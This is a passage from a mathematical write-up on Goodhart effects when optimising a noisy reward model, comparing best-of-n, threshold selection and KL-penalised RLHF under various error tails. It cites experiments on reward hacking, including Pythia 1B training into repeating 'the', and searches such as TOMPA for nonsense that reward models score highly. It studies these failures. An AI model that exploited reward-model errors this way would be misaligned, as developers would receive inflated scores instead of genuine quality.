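If the noise is normal, the remainder is exactly zero and the formula gives the familiar straight line. If the noise is bounded, the remainder becomes negligible compared with Var(X) as δ shrinks to zero. Gao and colleagues interpret the formula to mean that selection pressure is split between the goal and the noise in proportion to their variances.

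That reading works for bounded noise only if the score stays fixed while the noise becomes tiny. If the noise bound stays fixed and the score rises, the result is quite different, and it follows from the derivation above with the goal and the noise swapped. The noise now has the ceiling, and once it gets close to that ceiling, the goal rises by nearly a full point for every point of score.

Suppose we swap the roles in the running example, so that the goal is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, and the noise is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. At a score of 1.5, the straight line predicts a goal of 0.49, but the true expected goal is 1.04, because the noise can contribute at most 0.5 and here contributes about 0.46 on average. This doesn't contradict the lemma, which guarantees accuracy only as δ shrinks, but it means the lemma doesn't describe bounded noise or a bounded goal under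 very strong selection.

Gao and colleagues used the formula to interpret an experiment. They treated a large reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer, as the true goal. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it and selected answers by the smaller models' scores, with n as high as 60,000. The true score first rose and then fell. Under their formula it can only rise, so they concluded that the noise broke the formula's assumptions or that some other kind of Goodhart effect was at work. They also assumed a normal goal, and real answer quality probably has a maximum, but a maximum would not explain the decline either. By the marginal-gain identity, the expected goal cannot fall under independent normal error, whatever the goal's distribution.

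### The theorem for thin tails in general

Nothing essential depends on the error being exactly normal. The theorem of Kwa and colleagues for goals without an upper bound needs only an independent, thin-tailed error and a goal with a finite mean. In exact terms, if

P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to 0 as t grows,

then E[V | X + V > t] grows without limit.

The proof compares candidates with goals below c to candidates with goals above c + 1, where c can be any level, however high. To clear the threshold t, a candidate in the lower group needs an error above t − c, while an error above t − c − 1 is enough for anyone in the upper group. The upper group's requirement is one point lower, and under the condition this makes it overwhelmingly more likely to be met as t rises. The upper group may be a tiny share of the pool, but that share is fixed while its advantage keeps growing, so the lower group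 eventually all but disappears from the selected candidates. The selected candidates' average goal then exceeds c.

With a ceiling, that last step fails, since there is nobody above c + 1 once c is within a point of the ceiling. The remedy is to shrink the gap. Choose a small ε and compare candidates more than 2ε below the ceiling with candidates less than ε below it. By the definition of the ceiling, the better group makes up some positive share p of the pool. Then, among the candidates that clear t,

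(number in the worse group)/(number in the better group) ≤ (1/p) × P(X > t − b + 2ε)/P(X > t − b + ε),

where the numbers are expected ones. If the ratio on the right tends to zero, the worse group's share vanishes. Its average goal can't drag the total down in the meantime, because selection by a score with independent error never lowers a group's average. So the expected goal of the selected candidates is eventually at least b − 2ε, less an amount that vanishes. Since ε can be as small as we like and no goal exceeds b, the limit is b.

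The adapted proof needs a slightly stronger assumption than the original. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical appendix to Kwa and Thomas's post, notes that the original argument works if the ratio goes to zero for a single fixed step size, which need not be 1. With a ceiling, the ratio has to go to zero for every step size, however small, because the proof compares values within a narrow band below the ceiling.

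An artificial example meets the original condition but not the stronger one. Let the error be a whole number k = 0, 1, 2, ..., with probability proportional to exp(−k²), and let the goal be uniform between 0 and 1. Errors more than a point above a high threshold are vanishingly rare, so the original condition holds. But at a threshold of exactly 10, every candidate with an error of 10 or more passes regardless of its goal, and the average goal is 0.5. At 10.9, nearly all the candidates that pass have an error of 10 and a goal above 0.9, so the average is about 0.95. At 11 it is back to 0.5. As the threshold rises, the expected goal keeps going up and down without settling. Normal error has no such jumps and satisfies the stronger condition.

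Kwa and colleagues also ran a simulation, drawing up to 65,536 candidates and repeating each selection 100 times. The goal's standard deviation was twice the error's. When the error was normally distributed, the winner's goal value rose steadily with the number of candidates, as the theorem predicts. The simulated goal had no ceiling, so the results support the direction of the effect but couldn't show the goal value levelling off.

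### Thin-tailed but nearly exponential

A proof that the goal reaches its ceiling gives no idea of how long that takes, and for some thin-tailed errors it takes much longer than for normal ones. Suppose the error's density falls like exp(−(x/s)^δ), where s sets the scale and δ is above 1. The normal distribution is the case δ = 2. The argument used for normal error gives an expected shortfall of about

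(αs/δ) × (ln n)^(1/δ − 1).

The shortfall shrinks only as fast as the spread of the largest of n draws, which Majumdar and colleagues found to scale with the same power of ln n.

Going from a thousand candidates to a billion triples ln n. By this formula, the shortfall then drops by about 42% if the error is normal, but by only about 10% if δ is 1.1. Both errors are thin-tailed, so by the theorem the winner is perfect in the limit in both cases, but with δ = 1.1 a chooser could easily miss the improvement from having a million times as many candidates.

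## Exponential-tailed error leaves the goal short of its ceiling

With Laplace error, an error of a given size is always the same number of times as common as one a point larger, however large both are. This is enough to stop the goal short of its ceiling. At scale s, the density of an error x is proportional to exp(−|x|/s). If the score u is above the ceiling b, every candidate with that score has a positive error, u − v, so Bayes' rule makes the density of V at v proportional to

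f_V(v) × exp(−(u − v)/s) = f_V(v) × exp(v/s) × exp(−u/s).

The last factor is the same for every v, so it cancels, leaving f_V(v) × exp(v/s), which does not contain u. Once the score is above the ceiling, the distribution of the goal therefore stays the same as the score rises, and further selection does not improve the goal.

In the running example, with a goal uniform between 0 and 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, s is 0.2/√2, or about 0.141. A candidate with a score of either 1.1 or 50 has a 51% chance of a goal above 0.9 and a 2.8% chance of a goal below average.

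About one candidate in 14 scores above 1, so the plateau begins early. In a pool of 100, the winner almost always scores above 1, and its expected goal is within a thousandth of the limit. Drawing a million more candidates would not noticeably improve the winner on average.

The factor exp(v/s) is an exponential tilt with a fixed strength of 1/s. Normal error also produces an exponential tilt, but its strength grows with the score. *A Gibbs Conditional theorem under extreme deviation* (2016) extends a classical result that also has a fixed tilt. If the average of many independent draws exceeds a level a, the distribution of any one draw approaches its original distribution with a tilt that depends only on a. The other draws act as the error, because the logarithm of their sum's density falls at a nearly constant rate near the total they must reach.

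### The height of the plateau

For a uniform goal, averaging v with weights exp(v/s) gives the plateau:

1/(1 − exp(−1/s)) − s.

The plateau is 0.859 in the running example. When s is small, it is about 1 − s, so it approaches the ceiling as the judge improves. When s is large, it is about 0.5 + 1/(12s), which approaches the average as s grows. The plateau is 0.90 for s = 0.1, 0.66 for s = 0.5 and 0.54 for s = 2.

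El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved the same formula for an exponential error, which is never negative. When the threshold is above the ceiling, a candidate needs a positive error to clear it, so the absence of negative errors makes no difference. They explain the result by the fact that the exponential distribution is memoryless. An exponential error that exceeds a given value does so by s on average, whatever the value. A worthless candidate needs a larger error than a perfect one to clear the threshold, but once both have cleared it, their average scores are the same.

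They also express the plateau in terms of the noise-to-signal ratio ε, the error's standard deviation divided by the goal's, but they take the variance of the uniform goal to be 1 instead of 1/12. For small ε, the plateau is about 1 − ε/√12, not 1 − ε√12 as they state. At ε = 0.1, that is 0.97 instead of 0.65, so the plateau is much less of a problem for a fairly accurate judge than their formula implies.

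Laplace error gives a higher expected goal than normal error at some levels of selection. At a score of 1, the expected goal is 0.859 with Laplace error and 0.840 with normal error of the same standard deviation. The two are equal at a score of about 1.06, which one candidate in 18 exceeds, and normal error gives the higher expected goal at all scores above that.

The plateau also depends on how many candidates are close to perfect. The table uses the same four goal distributions as the comparison under normal error, but with Laplace error of scale 0.141.

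| Goal near the ceiling | Average candidate | Plateau |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten perfect, others uniform | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Falling to zero in a straight line | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Proportional to exp(−1/D) | 0.26 | 0.53 |

In the last row, unlimited selection finds a candidate about twice as good as the average but only halfway up the scale. With normal error, the same goal would eventually reach 1.

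Reducing s raises the plateau, and averaging two judges' scores does this surprisingly well. If their Laplace errors are independent, averaging reduces the standard deviation of the error by only 29%, but the tail falls twice as fast because the two errors must add up to twice their average. This raises the plateau from 0.86 to 0.93.

### The slope of the log density

The three possible limits under independent error, saturation, plateau and return to the average, all follow from one property of the error's density. Let h(x) be the rate at which the logarithm of the density falls at x:

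h(x) = −(d/dx) ln f_X(x).

For normal error, h(x) is x/σ², which keeps growing. For Laplace error, it is 1/s at every positive x. If the density falls like 1/x⁴, as it does for Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom, h(x) is about 4/x, which shrinks towards zero.

At a score of u, a perfect candidate needs an error of u − b, and a candidate with shortfall D needs an error of u − b + D. The larger error is less common by a factor of

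exp(−(the integral of h from u − b to u − b + D)).

Suppose the goal has a floor as well as a ceiling, so that D is bounded. If h grows without limit, this factor goes to zero for every positive D, so only candidates at the ceiling remain and the goal approaches its ceiling. If h tends to a positive constant c, the factor tends to exp(−cD), and the goal reaches the same plateau as under Laplace error with s = 1/c. If h tends to zero, the factor tends to 1 for every D, so the score carries no information about the goal, which returns to its average.

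The same function also gives the direction of change at an ordinary score. Raising u by a small amount δ multiplies the weight on each v by about 1 − δ × h(u − v), so

slope of E[V | U = u] = −Cov(V, h(u − V) | U = u).

For normal error, this reduces to the variance formula from the previous section. In general, the expected goal rises with the score if h is increasing over the range of errors that could have produced that score, stays level if h is constant there, and falls if h is decreasing there.

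Bayesian statisticians have studied a version of this problem in which V is an unknown quantity with a prior distribution and U is a measurement of it. They ask what to believe when the measurement lies far outside the range that the prior makes plausible. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) traces the use of heavy-tailed distributions for such conflicts to Bruno de Finetti in 1961, with a first analysis by Dennis Lindley in 1968 and a formal theory in the 1970s. O'Hagan and Pericchi's review, *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, covers proofs that some sources of information lose all influence in the limit, starting with the case of a single measurement of a single quantity. Statisticians often want the measurement to lose its influence, because a wild measurement should not overturn a sound prior, but it also means that selecting on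 the measurement achieves nothing.

### Tails on either side of the exponential

Suppose the error's density is proportional to exp(−(|x|/s)^k). For positive x, h(x) = (k/s) × (x/s)^(k−1), which grows without limit as x increases when k is above 1, stays constant when k is 1 and shrinks to zero when k is below 1. The exponential tail, k = 1, is therefore the boundary between tails where the expected goal approaches its maximum and tails where it returns to its average. The table gives the expected goal when the goal is uniformly distributed and s = 0.141.

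| k | Score of 2 | Score of 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.5 |

The three judges have very different limits but give similar results at a score of 2. Even at a score of 1,000, which no real pool would produce with any of them, the goal is far from its limit when k is 0.9. Near the boundary, the limit is a poor guide to what a chooser will see, and h at the scores that actually occur is a better one.

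The logistic distribution has a rounded peak and exponential tails, and like the Laplace it appears in models of firms' efficiency. Its h(x) is (1/s) × tanh(x/(2s)), which rises to 1/s. When the error has a standard deviation of 0.2, the scale parameter s is about 0.110, and the expected value of a uniform goal levels off at 0.89 as the score rises, compared with 0.86 for the Laplace. The expected goal is 0.847 at a score of 1 and within a thousandth of its limit at 1.5.

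A judge's error can also look normal on nearly all candidates and still have an exponential tail. Suppose the error's density follows a normal curve with σ = 0.2 up to 0.6, which is three standard deviations, and then falls exponentially at the relative rate it has at that point. That rate is 0.6/0.04 = 15, so the expected goal levels off at about 0.93 instead of approaching 1. Only about one error in 700 is above 0.6, so a developer who checked the judge on a few hundred candidates would probably not notice the difference.

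### Irregular tails

If h never approaches a limit, the criterion gives no definite answer. When h eventually stays between two positive values, the expected goal stays between the two corresponding plateaus. Suppose h alternates between 5 and 10 over longer and longer stretches of errors. For a uniform goal, the expected value then keeps moving between about 0.81 and 0.90.

Errors that jump from one value to another cause worse problems, as the whole-number errors in the previous section showed. An exercise by Kwa and Thomas uses a normal goal and an error with a much heavier tail, equal to 2ⁿ with probability 2/3ⁿ for n = 1, 2, 3, .... If the goal is instead uniform between 0 and 1, its average is 0.5 at a threshold of 1,024, about 0.63 at 1,024.63 and 0.5 again at 1,025. This rise and fall repeats at every later power of two, so the expected goal does not approach a limit as the threshold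 rises. With a smooth tail this heavy, it would return to the average.

Best-of-n gives a different result with the same judge. Several candidates often tie for the largest error, and the one with the highest goal value is then selected. In large pools, the selected candidate's expected goal value is about 0.59.

Threshold selection and best-of-n selection can give even more different results. In another of Kwa and Thomas's examples, the errors are 0, 100, 200 and so on, and an error of 100k has probability proportional to 1/k!. This tail is thinner than that of any exponential distribution. But a threshold of 250 admits only the candidates with an error of 300 or more, and all of them, so their average goal is 0.5. The same is true of nearly all other thresholds. In best-of-n selection, the winner's expected goal depends on how many candidates tie for the largest error. In very large pools,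 it keeps rising and falling between about 0.70 and nearly 1 as the pool grows.

### Two meanings of "light"

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) summarise earlier results in a table that classifies outcomes by the tails of the goal and the error. If the goal and error are independent and both light-tailed, the table lists the outcome as benign, which means that the expected goal still approaches its maximum even though the correlation between score and goal falls to zero among the selected candidates. They call an outcome weak if the expected goal stays below some level that is lower than its maximum.

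A uniform goal with Laplace error contradicts that entry. The correlation is exactly zero once the threshold passes the ceiling, but the expected goal stays at 0.86, so the outcome is weak by their own definition. One of the two papers they credit for the entry is by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, who had proved the exponential case and called it weak.

Majka and El-Mhamdi count exponential tails as light, since their own example of a light-tailed goal is exponential. Their new proof for two light tails covers only a jointly normal goal and error, where the problem can't arise.

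The other paper they credit, by Kwa and colleagues, uses two different conditions. It defines a tail as heavy if exp(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive t. Laplace error doesn't meet this condition for any t below 1/s, so its tail counts as light. The theorem on threshold selection, however, requires P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) to go to zero. For Laplace error this ratio stays at exp(−1/s), which is about 1 in 1,200 in the running example. Kwa and colleagues say that the theorem only slightly strengthens the assumption of a light tail, but the stronger assumption excludes the Laplace and the logistic.

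The table's entry can also fail when the goal has no maximum. If the goal is normal and the error is Laplace, multiplying the goal's density by exp(v/s) shifts it toward higher values by Var(V)/s without changing its shape. As the score rises, the expected goal therefore levels off at E[V] + Var(V)/s. So "light" is a safe description only when it means thinner than exponential.

Plotting the data against an exponential distribution can help distinguish the two meanings. Kwa and colleagues made such a plot for 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat and scored by the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. The curve's bend indicated a tail thinner than exponential. The plot shows scores, not errors, but if quality has a floor and a ceiling, the score's tail eventually falls at the same rate as the error's. The sample size is a more serious limitation. If the scores were normal, the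 highest of 16,000 would typically be only about four standard deviations above the mean, and the tail could still turn exponential beyond that point.

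## Heavy-tailed error returns the goal to its average

When the error is heavy-tailed, very strong selection loses the gains that weaker selection makes. A perfect candidate needs less error than a worthless one to reach a very high score, but the smaller error is hardly more common than the larger one. The winner is therefore close to an average candidate with a very large error. The proof is short when the goal has a maximum.

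A candidate with goal v clears a threshold t when its error exceeds t − v. Compare the chance of that with the chance for a candidate whose goal is 0:

R(v) = P(X > t − v)/P(X > t).

Error is long-tailed if R(v) tends to 1 for every fixed v as t grows. By Bayes' rule, the density of V among the selected candidates is proportional to f_V(v) × R(v). Suppose the goal lies between a floor a and the ceiling b. R(v) rises with v, because a better candidate needs a smaller error to be selected, so R(v) lies between R(a) and R(b), which both tend to 1. Any group's share of the selected candidates is its share of the whole pool multiplied by a factor between R(a)/R(b) and R(b)/R(a). That factor tends to 1, so the goal's distribution among the selected candidates tends to its original distribution, and its expected value tends to E[V].

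In the running example with Student's t errors, P(X > x) falls like 1/x³. At a threshold of 10, R(1) is about (10/9)³, or 1.37, so selection can make any group at most about 37% more common than it was in the pool. At a threshold of 100, the limit is about 3%.

The result also holds without a floor, because R(b) still bounds R(v) from above and a finite mean ensures that very poor candidates contribute little to the average. For best-of-n, the same argument works with the density ratio f_X(u − v)/f_X(u), which also tends to 1 for Student's t.

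The argument also gives the speed of the return. With h again denoting how fast the log density falls, the density at u − v is about f_X(u) × (1 + v × h(u)) at a high score u, which gives

E[V | U = u] ≈ E[V] + h(u) × Var(V).

In the example, h(u) is about 4/u and Var(V) is 1/12, so the expected goal exceeds its average by about 1/(3u). Doubling a high score takes about eight times as many candidates and halves that advantage.

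### The longer proof for goals without a ceiling

Kwa and colleagues prove the same result for goals that can be arbitrarily large. A huge score could then come from a huge goal instead of a huge error, and they need extra conditions to rule that out. Their theorem assumes that the goal and the error are independent and that:

- the goal has a finite mean;
- the error is subexponential, meaning that the sum of two independent errors is about twice as likely as a single error to exceed a high level;
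- for some p above 1, t^p × P(V > t)/P(X > t) tends to 0, so the goal's tail is thinner than the error's by more than a factor of t.

The second condition means that when two errors add up to a very large total, almost always one of them is very large and the other is ordinary, rather than both being moderately large.

The proof, which first appeared in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, compares the integral of v × f_V(v) × R(v) with the integral of v × f_V(v), which is the ordinary mean. It divides the range of goal values into four regions using a cut-off k. As t grows, k must grow without limit, but slowly enough that R(v) stays close to 1 for every v between −k and k. In the example Kwa and colleagues draw, t is 25 and k is 4, so the boundaries are at −4, 4 and 21.

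| Goal | Why selection hardly changes this region's contribution | With a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Below −k | Such goals are rare, and the finite mean makes their contribution vanish | Empty if there is also a floor |
| −k to k | R(v) is close to 1 | Contains nearly all candidates |
| k to t − k | Clearing t would take a large goal and a large error together | Empty |
| Above t − k | Goals this large are much rarer than errors this large | Empty |

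The third region is the hardest because the goal there can be almost as large as t, so the share of selected candidates that fall in it has to shrink faster than 1/t. Kwa and colleagues prove this by comparing the goal with a second copy of the error, whose tail is heavier than the goal's, and applying the subexponential condition to the two errors. They then use a similar but easier split to show that the integral of f_V(v) × R(v), the denominator in Bayes' rule, tends to 1.

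If the goal has a ceiling b, no candidates fall in the last two regions once k is larger than b. The condition on the goal's tail holds automatically, because P(V > t) is zero for any t above b. The error only has to be long-tailed, which is a slightly weaker condition than being subexponential. The difference matters little in practice, since Kwa and colleagues note that long-tailed distributions that aren't subexponential are hard to construct.

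The ceiling matters more because it rules out the opposite outcome, in which the error returns to its average and the goal accounts for all of a very high score. The theorem gives that outcome, with the goal and error swapped, when the goal has no ceiling and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the error's. When the goal has a ceiling and the errors are independent of it and long-tailed, strong enough selection returns the goal to its average, however small the errors usually are.

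### Why moderate selection does better

The expected goal starts and ends at its average but rises well above it in between. The table uses the running example with Student's t errors. As before, the second column is the pool size in which one candidate on average beats the score.

| Score | Candidates | Expected goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 1.06 | 26 | 0.88 |
| 1.5 | 370 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 0.71 |
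| 3 | 8,600 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 52,000 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 500,000 | 0.54 |

At a score of 1.06, a perfect candidate must have an error of 0.06 and a worthless one an error of 1.06, which is about 700 times less common. At a score of 2, the errors are 1 and 2, and the larger is only 15 times less common. That ratio falls to 2.4 at a score of 5 and to 1.08 at a score of 50. Higher scores distinguish the two candidates less well because the error density drops steeply just outside the centre but is nearly flat far out.

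The winner's score varies from pool to pool, so the expected goal under best-of-n is an average over this curve. It rises from about 0.84 for the best of 10 to 0.86 for the best of 25, then falls to 0.82 for the best of 100, 0.71 for the best of 1,000, 0.61 for the best of 10,000 and 0.52 for the best of a million. The best of 1,000 is about as good as the best of three. With threshold selection, the chooser does best by keeping about the top 8%, whose average goal is 0.87.

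El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot the same rise and fall for a uniform goal when the error's density falls like 1/x^3.5. Kwa and colleagues also found it in their simulation with heavy-tailed errors, again with no ceiling on the goal. In five of the six combinations they tried of a goal with a lognormal or Student's t error, the winner's goal began to decline at around 100 to 1,000 candidates, and in the sixth at around 100,000. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, the winner's goal never rose noticeably above the average.

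A chooser who knows both distributions can calculate the best score directly, and the log-slope h gives a quick upper limit on it. For these Student's t errors, h rises until the error reaches 0.2 and then falls. At any score above 1.2, even a perfect candidate must have an error of more than 0.2, so the expected goal falls as the score rises. The best score is therefore no more than 0.2 above the ceiling.

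If the distributions are unknown, someone has to measure the true quality of winners at several pool sizes. The smaller pools can all be drawn from one large pool. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, generated 4,096 answers to each question and repeatedly drew sets of 1 to 1,024 from them. On school mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where a program can check the answers, the winner's accuracy typically rose and then fell as the sets grew, while the reward model's score kept rising. Heavy-tailed independent error would produce such a peak, but so would a reward model that systematically overrates certain wrong answers, and the accuracy curve alone doesn't show which is the cause.

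The measurement doesn't need to be very precise, because the curve is fairly flat near its top. In the running example, any pool of 10 to 50 candidates comes within 0.02 of the best result. The greater danger is stopping the trial too early. A developer who tested pools of up to 25 would see only improvement, and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that a pool of 1,000 would be better.

### Two cases where the limit misleads

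Suppose that 99% of a judge's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the other 1% are normal with a standard deviation of 1.735. The judge is usually precise but occasionally makes a large error. The overall standard deviation is again 0.2. The tail is still thin because the larger errors are also normal, so the theorem for thin tails implies that the goal eventually approaches its ceiling. The table shows what happens before then.

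| Score | Candidates | Expected goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1.13 | 120 | 0.94 |
| 1.3 | 300 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 350 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 19,000 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 3 billion | 0.72 |

Up to a score of about 1.1, nearly all candidates have ordinary errors, and the goal rises as it would with a precise normal judge. An ordinary error would have to be at least five standard deviations to produce a score of 1.5, so the judge misread practically every candidate with that score. Errors from misreading are spread so widely that an error of 1.5 is only moderately rarer than one of 0.5, so such a score gives little information about the goal. At still higher scores, the thin tail of these larger errors makes the expected goal start to rise again.

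It would return to 0.94 at a score of about 54, and reaching that score would take more than 10²⁰⁰ candidates. The limit of 1 is correct, but a chooser who relied on it would draw thousands of candidates and do far worse than with a hundred.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang report a similar rise, fall and second rise for a uniform goal with lognormal error, but the second rise may not be real, since they warn that their numerical calculations may be unreliable. The lognormal distribution is long-tailed, so the expected goal must eventually return to its average. For the parameters they plot, among errors above a given level, the share just above it increases up to a level of about 2.4 and then decreases. The expected goal must therefore rise with the threshold up to about 2.4 and fall from about 3.4 onwards, which leaves only a narrow range in which it could fall and rise again.

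The limit is also misleading when a heavy-tailed error has a maximum. Suppose the errors in the running example follow the Student's t distribution but never exceed 5. The highest possible score is then 6, which only a perfect candidate with an error of 5 can reach. The tail is no longer strictly heavy, and the goal approaches its ceiling in the limit.

Up to a score of 5, the limit on the error makes no difference to the expected goal, which peaks at 0.88 and falls to 0.57 as before. Above 5, the limit begins to exclude poor candidates. A score of 5.5 requires a goal of at least 0.5, and the expected goal is 0.77. At 5.9 it is 0.95. But only about one candidate in 180,000 scores above 5, and one in 24 million scores above 5.9. Matching the expected goal of the best of 25 takes a pool of a few million candidates. If the largest possible error were 100 instead of 5, the expected goal would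 start to recover only with pools of about 40 billion.

How the judge's errors are capped also matters. If errors above 5 are reduced to exactly 5 instead of never occurring, about one candidate in 74,000 has an error of 5, and those candidates' scores differ only because their goals do. A pool of a million contains about 14 of them, and the best has an expected goal of about 0.93.

Kwa and colleagues point out that a real reward model has finitely many possible inputs, because it accepts only a limited number of tokens, the pieces of text that language models process. Its scores therefore have a maximum and can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. They call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well up to those values. This definition is sensible for a chooser, who will probably never draw enough candidates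 to get near the maximum.

### Penalising distance from a base model

Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in training rather than in choosing among finished answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to score highly on a reward model. They usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the trained model and the base model it started from, hoping that a model that stays close to its base can't exploit the reward model's errors very much.

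Their first theorem shows that this fails if the base model's scores are heavy-tailed. For any target, however high, and any KL divergence, however small, there is a distribution of outputs whose average score exceeds the target and whose divergence from the base is below the limit. To construct it, they choose a high score t and raise the total probability of scores above t to c/t, for some constant c. This raises the average score by roughly c or more. The cost in KL divergence is at most about

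(c/t) × ln(1/P(U > t)).

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero while the gain does not.

The running example shows how little KL divergence this takes. With Student's t errors, the chance of a score above 1,000 is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹². Raising it to one in a thousand increases the average score by about 1.5 and takes 0.019 nats. Raising the chance of a score above a million to one in a million gives the same increase with about 0.00003 nats. The expected goal changes by less than 0.001 in either case, because at least 99.9% of outputs are the same as before.

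Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models, which generate text one token at a time, and prove a contrasting result for thin tails. For a goal with a ceiling, the contrast follows from the formula for the best penalised model, which multiplies the base probability of each output by exp(U/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Since U = V + X, this factor equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). If the error is independent of the goal and the average of exp(X/β) is finite, the model therefore reweights each value v of the goal by exp(v/β), whatever the error's distribution.

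For normal error that average is always finite, so weakening the penalty brings the goal to its ceiling. For Laplace error of scale s, the average is finite only when β is greater than s. As β falls towards 0.141, the scale in the running example, the expected goal approaches 0.86, the same plateau that selection reaches. For heavy-tailed error the average is infinite for every β, so no best model exists, and training can raise the penalised score without limit.

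The theorem shows that bad solutions exist, but not whether training will find them. Kwa and colleagues say this depends on how training proceeds, and they expect that more often the score and the divergence will both grow. They deliberately produced the failure by training Pythia 1B, a small language model, on a reward model's score plus a heavy-tailed bonus for the number of times a text used the word "the", while adjusting the penalty to keep the divergence near a target. The model first wrote reasonable text with a few extra uses of "the". By the end it wrote almost nothing but that word, and its score had passed a billion.

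*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that best-of-n avoids the severe form of this problem. It proves that if the tail of the rewards falls like exp(−x^θ), the winner's expected reward grows no faster than (ln n)^(1/θ). However, this bound limits the score rather than the goal. When θ is below 1 and the error itself has such a tail, the error is long-tailed, so the goal still returns to its average, although the score's slow growth means that this takes more candidates.

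### Measurements of reward models' tails

Whether this happens with real reward models depends on their errors, which are hard to observe, so Kwa and colleagues measured the scores instead. They studied a reward model based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha, both of which had done reasonably well on a standard test of reward models.

They first scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The smaller model's scores looked approximately normal. Starling's had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, with one outlier, but a comparison with the exponential distribution was inconclusive about whether the tail was heavy. They also used the Hill estimator, which averages the logarithms of the ratios between the highest scores and a cut-off. For a power-law tail, the estimate should settle at a constant value as the cut-off changes. Starling's estimate was about 0.20 at high cut-offs,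 which would correspond to a tail falling like 1/x⁵, but it fluctuated at lower ones.

The 16,000 Llama texts from the previous section are better evidence than random tokens because a language model wrote them. Starling's scores on these texts were close to normally distributed, with a slightly longer tail on the low side, and the Hill estimator never stabilized. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the scores were consistent with a light tail.

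Sampling can't reveal very rare inputs, so they also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method developed for finding inputs that defeat a model's safeguards. The best sequence scored only 2.24 and was extremely improbable under Llama, with a log-probability of about −1,340. A model that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by about 13.35 nats and raise its average score by less than 0.03. A developer could instead take the best of about 1.7 million ordinary answers for the same divergence. The search found nothing close to the enormous scores at low divergence that the theorem requires, but it covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

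In more recent work, Zhang and colleagues also write that widely used open reward models often appear approximately light-tailed on prompts like those in the models' training data. Their plots for a reward model based on Qwen2.5-0.5B are consistent with this. To study heavy tails, they had to create them by raising the absolute value of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. When they trained on these scores with a KL penalty, a stronger reward model's ratings of the answers rose and then collapsed. A penalty that reacts more strongly to large changes in probability prevented the collapse.

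This experiment also shows why a heavy-tailed score is not necessarily a problem for best-of-n. Raising scores to the 8th power in this way keeps them in the same order, so best-of-n picks the same candidates. If the original error was normal and independent of the goal, the winner's goal still approaches its ceiling, even though the new scores are heavy-tailed. The long-tail proof doesn't apply because the new error depends on the goal. Similarly, taking the logarithm of a heavy-tailed score makes its tail lighter but doesn't change which candidate wins. A chooser can predict the outcome from the tail of the scores only if, on the scale being measured, the score is the goal plus an independent error.

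Hsu and colleagues also estimated reward tails, from 1,024 answers to each of 500 prompts, and found large differences between prompts. They rescaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1, so a "heavy tail" in their sense means that many answers score close to the maximum. Their estimates therefore don't show whether an unbounded error is heavy-tailed.

Light tails on ordinary text may also be weak evidence about the error on inputs that strong optimisation finds. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack called TOMPA, which searches directly over token sequences and finds nonsense that reward models score extremely highly. The nonsense has a low true value and a huge error. This failure differs from one in which large errors are equally likely on good and bad answers.

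Kwa and colleagues reached a similar view of the experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which the true score rose and then fell. They accepted that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed independent error, which could explain the fall. But the open models they measured appeared light-tailed, so they thought it more likely that the size of the error depended on the quality of the answer.

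## Error whose size depends on the goal

Some candidates are harder to judge than others. A clear answer to a familiar question usually gets about the mark it deserves, while a vague or bluffing one may get almost any mark. Kwa and colleagues suspected that OpenAI's reward models made errors whose size depended on the quality of the answer. If the candidates that are hard to judge also tend to be poor, selecting strongly on the score can do worse than a random draw, which is impossible when error is independent of quality. This can happen even when every error is normally distributed and the errors average zero at every level of quality.

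### When poor candidates are harder to judge

The goal is still uniform, as in the running example, but we now call candidates with goal values below 0.4 poor and the rest good. The judge's errors are normal with mean zero for all candidates. Their standard deviation is 0.2 for good candidates, as before, and 0.4 for poor ones.

To score u, a perfect candidate needs an error of (u − 1)/0.2 standard deviations, and the best of the poor candidates needs (u − 0.4)/0.4. At a score of 1.2, the perfect candidate needs 1 standard deviation and the poor one needs 2, so the score is a sign of a good candidate. At 1.6, both need 3. At 2, the perfect candidate needs 5 and the poor one needs 4. Normal errors above 4 standard deviations are about 110 times as common as errors above 5.

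| Score | Candidates | Chance that the candidate is poor | Expected goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 11 | 11% | 0.78 |
| 1.25 | 80 | 13% | 0.82 |
| 1.5 | 1,300 | 32% | 0.73 |
| 1.75 | 24,000 | 80% | 0.43 |
| 2.0 | 350,000 | 99% | 0.32 |
| 3.0 | 420 billion | nearly 100% | 0.34 |

A random draw has an expected goal value of 0.5, so with a few hundred thousand candidates, picking at random would work better on average than picking the highest score. The judge seems fairly good on ordinary candidates, where the correlation between score and goal is 0.70.

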